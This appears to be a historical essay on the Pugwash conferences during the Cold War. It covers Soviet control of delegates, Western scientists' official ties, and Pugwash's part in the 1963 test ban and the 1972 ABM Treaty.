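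Under the directives, delegates to the Kitzbühel conference that September were to get the participants to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East, where American troops had landed in Lebanon in July. They were also to publicise the achievements of Soviet science. Their orders for a smaller conference near Vienna in 1959 were to insist on a complete end to nuclear tests and demolish the "unjustified objections" of the Americans and British about verification. Rotblat remembered the discussions there as very heated.

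Topchiev opened at Kitzbühel by reading out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev. He reported afterwards that the audience applauded, but that some Western scientists took the telegram as proof that the Soviet participants merely repeated their government's position. He said his delegation persuaded them that it instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. Both readings could be partly right, because a leader might send greetings to people he listened to and also to people he controlled. It is much less certain that the doubters changed their minds, since the only evidence is Topchiev's report to the Academy's Presidium, which had given him his instructions.

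Soviet delegates' reports home are unreliable on how well they carried out their orders, because a delegate who wanted to go to the next conference had to show that he had defended the Party line at the last one. Topchiev told the Presidium that the Soviet point of view had prevailed in the Vienna Declaration against forceful opposition. But the declaration did not single out the West for blame, and so fell far short of the directives. After the 1960 Moscow conference, Pugwash's official statement described the atmosphere as "cordial and constructive", while the Soviet delegation reported arguments with the Americans from the start and accused Doty in particular of provoking them. Reporting a quarrel with an American helped a delegate show that he had defended the Party line. Lüscher borrows the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase "speaking Bolshevik" for the language of such reports.

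In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, Krige comments on the Chinese government's similar control of its scientists and adds that other delegations had national strategies too. The warning is fair because some Western participants were government advisers. But an American who ignored the State Department's wishes could usually expect disapproval in Washington, whereas a Soviet scientist who ignored his directives might never travel abroad again.

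### Pugwash in the Soviet press

The Central Committee saw a domestic use for Pugwash. On 2 August 1957, less than a month after the first conference, it adopted a plan suggested by the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who had noticed growing opposition to nuclear tests among scientists abroad and thought their authority would sway public opinion. The committee ordered a large scientific conference in the Soviet Union and extensive press coverage of Pugwash, and told the Soviet participants to promote the new conference to their Western contacts.

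By 13 August, on the Party's orders, 198 scientists had signed a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the latest Soviet proposal to suspend tests. Three days later Topchiev published an article in *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, and Skobeltsyn published an almost identical one in *Izvestiia*, the government newspaper. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow. Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told them that their government "stands on the same point of view as we do" on nuclear weapons and tests. The meeting's resolution combined a call for disarmament with a reminder that the Soviet Union had just tested intercontinental missiles.

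Many of the people in the hall may have agreed with everything that was said, because they had as much reason as anyone to fear a nuclear war. But nobody could tell from the meeting whether they did, since the Party had arranged it and would not have welcomed dissent. A Western reader could easily have misjudged the press campaign too. In November Rabinowitch published an optimistic account of the Soviet reaction to Pugwash in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Despite his Russian background, he had probably not seen the Central Committee's decision of 2 August.

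In later coverage, Soviet journalists presented Pugwash as a worldwide association of scientists whose aims closely matched the Party's, and left out points on which the two might disagree. Olšáková points out that officials in Eastern Europe always called it the "Pugwash movement", because in Soviet rhetoric it was part of a single world peace movement. In 1960 Pavlichenko co-wrote a book about the conferences, *Paguosh – eto mir* ("Pugwash Is Peace"). The Continuing Committee tried to keep clear of Soviet peace campaigns, but it had no control over what Soviet readers learned about Pugwash.

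### Carrying ideas home

The best argument for accepting such delegates was that they were close enough to their governments to pass ideas on to them. At Lac Beauport Szilard suggested that 10 to 15 American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks about disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea, and in Moscow he had the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of it. In June 1958 the three men proposed to Khrushchev that the Academy invite the Americans. They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop reductions to trade, and argued that more scientific exchange would ease tension between the two blocs. On 17 June the Central Committee's Presidium agreed and told them to prepare for the visit.

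Szilard's suggestion, made in a conversation in Quebec, reached the top of the Soviet leadership in less than three months. The talks did not take place that year, but Szilard revived the idea, and in August 1960 Topchiev told him that the Academy would host them. The scientists met straight after the Moscow conference, in what was the first meeting of an eventual standing Soviet-American study group on disarmament.

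This is good evidence that Topchiev had access to Soviet leaders, but weaker evidence that he could change their minds. Agreeing to receive some American scientists required little of them and suited their policy of peaceful coexistence. The delegates had much less effect on more important matters. On 30 September 1958, ten days after the ceremony for the Vienna Declaration, Khrushchev ended the nuclear test halt he had announced in March.

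Szilard had less success with another idea. In September 1959 he sent Khrushchev a paper defending nuclear deterrence, or the "balance of terror", which contradicted the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev delivered the paper to the Central Committee with a note describing it as an appeal to legalise nuclear weapons and draw up a "cynical price list of cities" for destruction. He advised against publishing it, because Soviet editors would have to add sharp criticism, which might damage relations with Szilard. Topchiev thus condemned the argument while protecting the man who had made it. He may have believed everything he wrote in the note, or he may have written it so that he could safely pass on the paper.

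### Influence in a centralised state

In the 1990s Evangelista and another political scientist, Thomas Risse-Kappen, argued that how ideas from abroad affect a country's policy depends on its domestic structure, meaning its political institutions, the relations between state and society, and its political culture. Foreigners with an idea have to reach the people who decide, and those people then have to be able to put it into practice.

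In the United States, a scientist with a proposal could approach a senator, an official, a newspaper or a foundation, but he needed a broad coalition because many others could block it. In the Soviet Union, very few people could reach the leaders, and nobody could lobby them openly. But a leader who accepted an idea did not have to worry about elections, independent newspapers or a hostile Senate, so the few people with access could have a large influence. On this view, Topchiev's closeness to the Party made him a poor witness to independent Soviet opinion but a good messenger to the leaders. At the 1957 conference, Kapitza would probably have been more candid but less able to act on what he heard.

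If the argument is right, outsiders should find it easier to promote their ideas but harder to get them adopted when a centralised state relaxes its control. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found this pattern in Soviet and Russian policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences. An international network of disarmament supporters had considerable success in the 1980s, but after 1989 its members were less effective even though they faced fewer constraints. This supports the argument, although the failing Soviet economy and the state's collapse soon afterwards could also explain why the network became less effective.

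Insiders also worked outside Pugwash. According to Physics Today, talks between American scientists and a group from the Soviet Academy helped persuade Moscow to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983. That month, the Soviet government proposed a treaty that drew substantially on a model by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried.

Spencer concludes from the same asymmetry that in Pugwash the West influenced the East more than the reverse. She argues that some Soviet scientists could affect policy while they had the leader's favour, whereas Western governments paid more attention to mass movements. She is a member of Canadian Pugwash, and her examples come mostly from the Gorbachev years, when the leadership was looking for new ideas. In the late 1950s the delegates served leaders who already had a disarmament policy and wanted support for it. A government that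 picks delegates for loyalty also tends to pick people who will avoid bringing home unwelcome ideas, or who will present them as Topchiev presented Szilard's paper. Soviet archives may never settle how often the delegates changed anyone's mind. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes on the website Russian Peace and Democracy, records that the archives held less than one might hope.

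### Recited and exploratory positions

A Western participant who suspected that a Soviet delegate was reciting instructions could still learn something from him. He could hear the official line and, unlike a reader of *Pravda*, ask questions about it. Sometimes he learned only which subjects the delegate would not discuss. In October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, Russell asked Topchiev what he thought of it. Topchiev skilfully avoided the question by saying that he could not get Soviet newspapers in Britain and that the English ones contradicted each other.

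An exploratory remark is more informative than a routine assurance because a delegate would be less likely to make it if his government weren't considering the idea. To use invented figures, suppose an American thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Moscow would consider letting foreign inspectors visit its test sites. A Soviet delegate tells him that Moscow sincerely wants a test ban. The delegate would say this in either case, so the American's estimate should not change. Suppose the delegate then asks how many inspections a year would satisfy the Americans. If he would do this 30 per cent of the time when Moscow was willing to consider inspections, and 3 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 91 per cent. If he never mentions inspections, the estimate should fall only to about 42 per cent, because he would usually say nothing about them even if Moscow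 were willing.

Several signs could help a listener to tell a recited position from an exploratory one:

- Several delegates using the same phrases have probably read the same directives, so their agreement should count as one opinion. The twin articles in *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* are a good example.
- Someone who is exploring a position can usually discuss its drawbacks or say what would change his mind, while someone reciting it tends to return to his opening statement.
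- A remark in a private side room deserves more attention than one in a full session with the interpreter present.
- A delegate takes a risk when he departs from the official line, so he has probably thought about it first.
- The best sign is what happens afterwards. When Topchiev wrote in 1960 that the Academy would receive the Americans, Szilard knew that somebody with real authority had approved it.

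None of these signs was conclusive. A government could instruct a delegate to sound spontaneous, and an unusual remark might be either his private opinion or an official feeler. A feeler was more useful to an official in Washington than a private opinion, because it came from people who could act on it.

The rule of individual capacity was useful here even when it was partly a fiction. It let a government disown an idea that was badly received, and it could protect a scientist who had gone slightly beyond his instructions. It is impossible to say how often either happened. Lüscher found little evidence about the informal talks, where delegates had the most room to depart from their directives, and he thinks it is difficult to judge how well the Party's controls worked.

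### Czechoslovakia

The Soviet government also controlled who attended from allied countries. In July 1960 František Šorm, president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received an invitation from Russell to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. According to Olšáková, the Soviet authorities consulted the Czechoslovak Party's Central Committee, forced a change of position and dictated which scientists would go. She also identifies Theodor Němec, the secretary of the Czechoslovak Pugwash committee, as a long-term agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence. Her source is his file in the state police archives, which is better evidence than historians have produced for Pavlichenko.

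Even under this control, the Czechoslovak scientists proposed an institute for peace research in Eastern Europe after they hosted the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary. Party officials rejected the proposal and criticised the delegates' report on the conference. Under pressure from Moscow, the Party also turned down a visit to Prague in May 1965 by three Harvard professors, Doty, Henry Kissinger and Marshall Shulman, who wanted to discuss international relations. The Czechoslovak political scientist Antonín Šnejdárek, who was keen on the institute, told his Academy that the refusal would probably lead the Americans to take their discussions about Germany to the Poles, and Kissinger's group to distance itself from Pugwash.

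## Government insiders among the Western participants

Unlike Moscow, Western governments did not select their countries' delegations, but many Western participants had official ties. In the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, Krige objects to treating only the communist delegates as servants of a state. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer could trust Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a West German physicist, to defend West German interests. Hans Thirring, an Austrian physicist, could represent his country at the International Atomic Energy Agency one day and attend Pugwash in a personal capacity the next. Krige thinks Wiesner needed no instructions because he would naturally present the views under discussion in official Washington.

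Krige is right about the ties, but the US government was divided. Rubinson, in Kraft and Sachse's book, explains that Eisenhower wanted his Science Advisory Committee to counterbalance enthusiasts for nuclear weapons, such as the physicist Edward Teller and the members of the Atomic Energy Commission. After the second Pugwash conference, Wiesner took one side of this dispute within the government when he told the committee and the President that a test ban would not endanger American security. Weizsäcker had publicly opposed his own government in 1957, when he and 17 other scientists declared that West Germany was better off without nuclear weapons.

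Kraft and Sachse write that senior British and American members deliberately invited some scientists with establishment ties, both to support Pugwash's claim of political neutrality and to gain access to government.

### Connections and conflicts of loyalty

A government adviser at Pugwash had to protect his government's secrets, and officials at home expected him to tell them what he learned. He had also promised the other participants not to reveal who had said what. He attended as an individual, so they were entitled to hear his own opinion, even when it differed from official policy.

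Suppose a Soviet physicist tells an American adviser over dinner that Moscow might accept three foreign inspections a year. The American government insists on ten, but the adviser privately thinks three would be enough. If he says so, the Soviet delegation may conclude that Washington will settle for three, but if he repeats the official figure, he is no longer speaking for himself. When he returns to Washington, an official asks who made the remark, because it would mean much more from Topchiev than from a junior chemist, but the adviser has promised not to say.

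A government connection divides a person's loyalties only when their obligations conflict on a matter they are dealing with. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born British physicist, worked on the atomic bomb during the war, first in Britain and then at Los Alamos. The Bodleian Libraries' *British Pugwash Group* papers include his notes for a later project with Rotblat on revising British nuclear policy after the Cold War. Peierls still had wartime secrets to keep, but it is hard to see how keeping them could have obliged him to defend the government's policy 50 years later.

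In 1960, Wiesner's duty to protect classified information conflicted with his role as an adviser to Kennedy, who was campaigning on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner recalled learning highly classified information about the gap that summer. He asked Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to have Kennedy's team briefed, but met with reluctance. Wiesner felt he "could not violate security", so he only tried to discourage the campaign from emphasizing the gap so much. Right after the inauguration, he and another adviser, Carl Kaysen, told Kennedy there was substantial evidence that the gap did not exist.

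Wiesner told this story 26 years later, and it reflects well on him. But if it is true, he went to Moscow that November with a secret he had kept even from the candidate he supported, so he could presumably keep it from Soviet physicists too.

### Moscow, 1960

Topchiev proposed the Moscow conference to the Central Committee in October 1959 and called it "politically advantageous for us". The organisers first planned it for April 1960, then for September. Rotblat later wrote that they postponed it mainly because of the American presidential election.

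In May a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. According to Lüscher, Topchiev wrote to the Western members of the Continuing Committee, encouraging them to speak out against American foreign policy. Rabinowitch replied that "all of us are very unhappy about the setback" to relations, which he attributed to the shooting down of an "observation plane". He regretted the damage without condemning either government. He held no government post that would have stopped him from criticising the flight, but a public statement made at Topchiev's request would have strengthened the claim that Pugwash was a Soviet front.

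The conference opened on 27 November, less than three weeks after Kennedy's victory, and was the first that Pugwash held in the Eastern bloc. The Soviet delegation was the largest so far. It included:

- Anatolii Aleksandrov, who had succeeded Kurchatov as director of the Institute of Atomic Energy.
- Vasilii Emel'ianov, chairman of the State Committee on the Use of Atomic Energy and head of the Soviet mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency.
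- Andrei Tupolev, the aircraft designer.
- Kapitza, whom Moscow had kept away from the first conference.

The Americans included Wiesner, Doty and Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within two months Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser and Rostow was deputy national security adviser. The Soviet participants were therefore talking to people who would soon see Kennedy regularly, although nobody had yet authorised them to speak for him.

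The main subject was disarmament, including a test ban, and the Soviet delegates reported constant arguments. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in Kennedy's White House, recounts in *A Thousand Days* (1965) that Rostow and Wiesner also saw Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, and urged him to release two captured American airmen. Kuznetsov mentioned the missile gap and warned that Moscow would respond if the new administration rearmed on a large scale. Rostow answered that any new weapons would make deterrence more stable, which was in the Soviet interest too. Kuznetsov brusquely dismissed this.

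If Wiesner's recollection is right, he was listening to the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov complain about a gap that Wiesner had reason to think did not exist. Saying so might have calmed Kuznetsov but would have revealed American intelligence.

The American and Soviet scientists who stayed on for separate talks got along better. The Soviet report called their discussion of US-Soviet relations candid, though Emel'ianov and the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov feared that the American government and press would obstruct further contact. In *Izvestiia*, Fedorov accused American newspapers of presenting the conference as "some sly maneuver of the Soviet Government". Alison Kraft's history of Pugwash in the 1960s, *From dissent to diplomacy* (2022), calls the Moscow meeting "a breakthrough in East-West dialogue".

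### Washington's changing view

In March 1960 Rabinowitch visited Kistiakowsky to win his support for the conferences. Kistiakowsky told him he was "not at all sure" of their value and described the visit in his diary as "a hard sell". After the Moscow conference, Wiesner reported directly to the State Department that the Soviet government was willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In 1987 he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been very important to his efforts for a ban as science adviser.

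Kennedy also sent greetings to the conferences. Kraft and colleagues note that messages from heads of state became part of the opening ceremony in the 1960s, and take them as a sign that governments considered Pugwash credible. The messages required little of a president, but they let an American scientist tell a nervous employer or foundation that the White House approved.

Kennedy's election probably did more than the Moscow conference to change Washington's view of Pugwash, because it brought Wiesner into the White House. In September 1963 the British embassy reported that Kennedy's officials were "very relaxed" about the coming conference in Dubrovnik, but still hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for "non-controversial subjects" such as aid to poor countries.

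Much of this standing depended on one administration. President Johnson sent greetings to a conference in India in early 1964. That September Doty and Wiesner cabled his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, from Czechoslovakia to ask for another message. Bundy refused, replying that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high". The next year Rotblat worried that a second refusal would look as if the American establishment had withdrawn its support. He had reason to worry, because what began as a favour was now expected, and its absence would be noticed publicly.

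The Vietnam War put American insiders in a harder position, because those active in both Pugwash and the Science Advisory Committee could no longer assume that the two had the same goals. Rubinson notes that the committee took part in research for the war, which Pugwash vigorously opposed. A 1968 memo on the committee's accomplishments listed more of them under "military technology" than under any other heading.

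### The Foreign Office's quiet help

Cockcroft, who had chosen scientists for Moscow at the Foreign Office's request, also passed its money on to Pugwash. According to the Zuckerman Archive's *Pugwash, 5/3/68* (1968), the Foreign Office gave two sums of £500 through him in 1962, when Pugwash held conferences in Cambridge and London. In *Minute, R. Press to SZ, 29/4/68*, Press (1968) told Zuckerman that host countries usually contributed to conferences, but that the money would never come directly from a government.

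The Foreign Office's £1,000 was worth about $2,800, slightly less than the Soviet Academy's contribution in Western currency. It was too little to buy control of Pugwash, and it was not unusual, since other hosts also contributed. But passing it through Cockcroft, a respected physicist, hid its source. The CIA had made secret grants on a much larger scale, but a suspicious participant who learned about Cockcroft's payments might not have cared much about the difference.

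Press had also spoken to Rotblat, who assured him that no foreign government had helped fund the central office. The Soviet Academy had contributed, so this was accurate only if the Academy did not count as part of the Soviet government.

By then Zuckerman was the British government's chief scientific adviser, and he was also helping to raise money for Pugwash. The Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Support for the Pugwash movement* contains 52 items, mostly about British fund-raising, including a proposed appeal in memory of Cockcroft, who died in 1967. In the spring of 1968 Zuckerman discussed with Powell and the physicist Brian Flowers how to keep Pugwash operating in London. The archive's *Pugwash, 1/4/68* (1968) records his opinion that the Ford or Nuffield Foundations were more likely to help than the government. He also reported that Mikhail Millionshchikov, who now led the Soviet group, had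 promised to match in sterling whatever the British raised.

If Zuckerman had asked ministers for a grant, he would have been both their adviser and an applicant. Looking to foundations avoided this conflict, though that may not have been his reason. Millionshchikov's offer was generous, but accepting it would have meant that half of any new money came from the Soviet side, and Pugwash's critics would have noticed.

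### Briefings, reports and a ban

The State Department quietly briefed Americans before they went to Pugwash, and Feld routinely sent the department the papers and statements afterwards. Sending the papers created little conflict, because participants had written them for circulation. Oral reports were more sensitive, since they could include impressions of particular people. Most American participants seem to have considered such reports part of their purpose in attending. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told Feld that Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that the State Department was discussing informally but had not yet adopted.

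Keeping the department interested could affect what an American said at the conference. After officials complained about the anti-Western tone of the statement from Karlovy Vary in 1964, Feld went to the next conference, in Venice, believing that many people in Washington saw it as a test. He told Rabinowitch that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" there than he normally would have. Nobody had given him twelve pages of directives, but he had still adjusted his position to please his government. Llewellyn Thompson of the State Department nevertheless complained again and warned that Washington would probably "not look with sympathy upon such meetings".

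Early in the decade the State Department also formally barred members of the advisory board of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress had created in 1961, from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. In his introduction to the 2019 forum, Evangelista cites the ban as an example of how the department limited scientists' independence. A board member might know which concessions the government was considering, and his remarks could be mistaken for an official offer more easily in a small meeting of Americans and Soviets than in a conference of a hundred people. The ban reduced that risk, but it also kept some of the best-informed Americans out of the talks where their knowledge would have been most useful.

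Bilateral meetings continued. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran its own series, including one in Moscow in March 1965. According to the academy's *RG XXI-B*, its committee decided after early 1966 to let Pugwash serve as the channel for several years, because Soviet scientists could now take part in Pugwash more easily. In December 1967 the Soviet Pugwash group hosted three days of talks in Moscow, and the academy's committee organised the American side.

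By then, people doing government work were taking part in the bilateral talks. A participant list held by the National Security Archive describes Kissinger as a Harvard professor and "White House Consultant", and George Rathjens as a division director at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. Disclosing these positions was fairer to the Soviet participants than omitting them, because it let them judge how official a remark might be.

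The American record of the December talks, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, is marked "confidential". According to a correction at the front, the record misspells the name of Academician Shchukin, an active Soviet participant, throughout. The record therefore identifies at least some speakers by name. This was normal for private notes, but any official who obtained a copy could learn what Shchukin had said, which the rule against attribution was supposed to prevent.

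Americans who discussed policy with Soviet officials might also have worried about the Logan Act of 1799. It makes it a crime for a citizen to deal with a foreign government, without authority, in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The Act has led to only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions, so the risk to Pugwash participants was very small, especially when the State Department had briefed them beforehand. An official who disapproved of a scientist's conversations in Moscow could harm him more, and much more easily, by having his security clearance withdrawn.

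### Suspicion of the insiders

Insiders made Pugwash more valuable to Moscow. Szilard was famous and inventive, but Wiesner could relay a Soviet proposal to the President. Evangelista notes that some American delegates kept in close contact with the White House partly to prove to foreign counterparts that they were worth talking to. That contact also gave Soviet hawks specific grounds for their existing suspicion that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

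Some people in the West were suspicious too. When the Continuing Committee considered starting a journal in 1962, its publicity officer, Wayland Young, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one. In 1966 Eaton complained that an "aggressively anti-communist" group, some of them linked to the CIA, had gained influence with each conference. Eaton resented losing control of the meetings he had once paid for, and Feld thought the complaint absurd. But Eaton was right that scientists with official connections had become more important since 1957.

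In 1968 Jeremy Stone, a leading figure in the Federation of American Scientists, heard that some people thought he worked for the CIA. He wrote to Feld to deny it, and Feld replied that he had never doubted Stone's independence. Stone could do little more than deny the rumour, because he could not prove that he had no secret employer. A public post was easier to deal with, since everyone knew about it and could take it into account.

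Feld welcomed the State Department's suggestions but told colleagues in 1967 that he would be "vastly disturbed" if the department began using Pugwash as a front for official policy. Rabinowitch reported that two senior figures in the National Academy of Sciences, Harrison Brown and Frederick Seitz, wanted some influence over how American participants behaved politically. He was confident they could not make the American group exclude people like Pauling or violent opponents of the war.

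The exchange was probably worth it in the early 1960s, because Pugwash would have had much less to offer either government without Wiesner and others like him, and their official ties were mostly public. By 1965 it was a worse exchange. The American Pugwash leaders no longer had a friendly White House but still had to worry about how their conduct looked in Washington, and people who distrusted official connections had no reason to trust them more.

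### The Japanese objection

Japanese scientists complained instead that the superpower delegates took deterrence for granted. Some regarded "the policy of depending on nuclear weapons for the prevention of war" as close to a betrayal of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which one of their leading members, the physicist Hideki Yukawa, had signed. Krige, drawing on the historian Akira Kurosaki's research, writes that much of the Japanese public and political elite shared the group's hostility to deterrence, even while the United States was pressing Japan to rearm.

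The Manifesto does not discuss deterrence by name. It describes an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as useful but not enough, because a country at war would build them again, and it urges governments to renounce war itself. Someone who accepts deterrence as a temporary arrangement can sign all of this. The Japanese scientists could still fairly ask how temporary the arrangement was, when participants discussed better inspections and more stable forces at meeting after meeting and never set a date for abolition.

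Pugwash gained access to governments by inviting their advisers, which made this likely. A scientist who rejected nuclear weapons altogether had little chance of becoming an adviser on them in Washington or Moscow, so the advisers were people who accepted the weapons, at least for the time being. Krige points out that many participants considered deterrence a necessary step towards disarmament, and that opponents of the bomb had no monopoly on conscience, which answers any suggestion that the insiders were cynical. But the Japanese critics objected to the insiders' assumptions, and a physicist from Kyoto who disputed them had no nuclear-armed government to report to.

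## What the back channel achieved and where suspicion limited it

In its own history on the Nobel Prize site, Pugwash claims "useful background roles" in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and several other agreements. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, sent the Soviet Academy of Sciences a similar list. Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to justify continued state support, so he had a reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Spencer knows of no independent proof for most of Millionshchikov's list but finds "abundant evidence" for Pugwash's role in the 1972 treaty.

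Four things together would show that Pugwash had influenced a policy:

- Somebody voiced the idea at a Pugwash meeting before the government in question adopted it.
- A known person carried it from the meeting to somebody in power.
- The person in power acted on it.
- No simpler explanation, such as a crisis or an official who already held the same view, accounts for the decision equally well.

The second is often hard to establish because the conferences were private, which Rubinson lists as one of the obstacles to research. The fourth is hard to establish because leaders tend to accept outside advice when it already suits them. Influence is also a matter of degree, since a scientist's argument might bring an agreement forward by a year without being necessary to it.

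If a government would have rejected a Pugwash proposal even from people it trusted completely, its interests explain the failure better than its distrust of Pugwash does.

### The test ban, 1962–63

Underground explosions were the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Distant seismographs could detect many of them but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The American and British governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev regarded such inspections as an excuse for spying.

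At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested a way to reduce the need for on-site inspections. Each nuclear power would allow sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed "black boxes", on its territory. They would record tremors without any foreign staff, and outside experts would later collect the records and check that nobody had tampered with them. Better records would leave fewer unexplained tremors to inspect. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting a few such stations and, more surprisingly, a small number of inspections each year.

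Soviet scientists had helped to make the proposal for automatic stations, and Khrushchev took it up in a letter within three months. But the Cuban missile crisis came between the conference and the letter, and it gave both Khrushchev and Kennedy a strong reason to want an agreement. The crisis can explain why Khrushchev made an offer, but not why he included automatic stations in it. Pugwash probably gave him a method for reaching an agreement that he had other reasons to want.

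The offer failed because Kennedy's government asked for considerably more inspections. In his letter, Khrushchev cited a private conversation in which Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had supposedly said that a few would be enough. Dean denied giving such a low number. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, the editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had talked reluctant colleagues into accepting inspections and that the Americans had then made him look foolish. Khrushchev had a motive to blame Washington, but such a misunderstanding is easy to believe.

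Dean was an official, so Pugwash was not to blame for what he said or didn't say. But an American adviser who gave his private opinion at a conference could mislead Moscow in the same way, because Soviet delegates rarely mentioned a number without permission and could reasonably assume the same of him. Governments seldom mistake an ordinary campaigner's opinions for an offer, so he is unlikely to do this kind of harm. The risk is greater when a go-between is well connected, though his connections are also what make him useful.

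In August 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It required no inspectors or black boxes, so it left out the scientists' most specific proposal.

Evangelista, in the commentary that closes Kraft and Sachse's book, doubts that expert advice produced the treaty. Scientists never agreed on how many inspections would reliably prevent cheating. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior figures in the Manhattan Project, took opposite sides. Evangelista thinks public outcry made governments deal with fallout. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, also gives popular protest a large part in arms control, and Spencer calls the "Ban the Bomb" marches a major impetus for the treaty. The terms fit that explanation well, because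 they ended the tests that frightened the public but let the weapons laboratories continue testing underground.

Pugwash probably influenced the test ban more through Jerome Wiesner and the contacts he made at its conferences. Carl Kaysen, his colleague in the White House, recalled in 2005 that Wiesner "was a driving force to do something about the test ban negotiations". Rubinson, in his chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, considers these years the high point of Pugwash scientists' influence in the United States. But Wiesner was already an adviser to Eisenhower and had formed his view of a test ban partly through official studies, so nobody can say how much his work on the ban owed to Pugwash.

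Distrust of Pugwash did not decide the fate of the partial test ban treaty. Opponents used Wiesner's Soviet contacts against it, but most senators and witnesses at the hearings assumed that Moscow would cheat on any agreement. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, replied that the treaty was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. A complete ban would have depended much more on inspection, and even if everyone had trusted Pugwash, it could hardly have persuaded either government's weapons designers to give up testing altogether.

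### How a defence can drive an arms race

In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), rockets meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. A number of American scientists disagreed with the many people who thought it obvious that such a defence would make a country safer.

Some invented figures illustrate their argument. Suppose two rivals have 200 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 60 per cent of the other's. The victim would have 80 left to fire back, enough to deter an attack. One side then builds a defence that can stop 60 warheads. Only 20 of the 80 would now get through, so its rival can no longer be sure of deterring an attack. To get 80 through again, the rival needs 350 warheads, because 140 would survive the surprise attack and the defence would stop 60 of those.

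The side with the defence now faces 350 warheads instead of 200 and has a reason to build more of its own. If its defence doesn't work, it is in greater danger than before. It may also have spent more than its rival, if warheads are cheaper than interceptors.

Defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. In the same example, the defence would stop less than a third of a full attack by 200 warheads but three-quarters of a retaliation by 80. It works best for a country that has already attacked and destroyed many of its enemy's weapons. If both sides have defences and think war is coming, each has more reason to fire first.

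In a 2022 case study of Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, Rani points out that this reasoning was unfamiliar to many Soviet participants. Their military still planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was imminent. Someone who accepted that plan had little reason to object that a weapon rewarded striking first.

### Persuading Soviet scientists

American scientists put the argument to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings between the two countries. The smaller meetings became known as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS) group and grew out of talks that Leo Szilard had proposed in 1958. Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet delegation, seems to have changed his mind in 1964. According to Rani, who relies heavily on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, he was deeply sceptical in January, the month of the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, but more sympathetic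 later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between.

The sources disagree about his views, and the two Americans may have overestimated their colleagues' powers of persuasion. But this is much better evidence than a general recollection that the meetings were useful, because it concerns a particular man and argument and a period of a few months. Spencer adds that Lev Artsimovich also opposed missile defences. Rotblat told Spencer in an interview that Pugwash was initially "largely a process of education" for both sides, and cited ABMs as a case where he could see it working.

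Soviet scientists could have read the argument for limiting missile defences in American journals, but those articles mostly discussed American interests. At a Pugwash meeting, a scientist could explain in person why limits would make the Soviet Union safer too, answer objections and try again at the next meeting. His Soviet colleagues could also judge whether he meant it. Still, some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash, including Andrei Sakharov, came to oppose missile defences through their own thinking and reading. The idea could therefore have reached Moscow without Pugwash, though the people who found it by themselves tended to be unusually independent of official opinion.

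### From the scientists to the treaty

Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin rejected the idea, although Soviet scientists may have been explaining it to him since 1964.

Rani reports that at a Pugwash conference that year a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and that this caught political leaders' attention. Soviet officials also attended the SADS meeting in Moscow in December. Formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), began in 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles.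 In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

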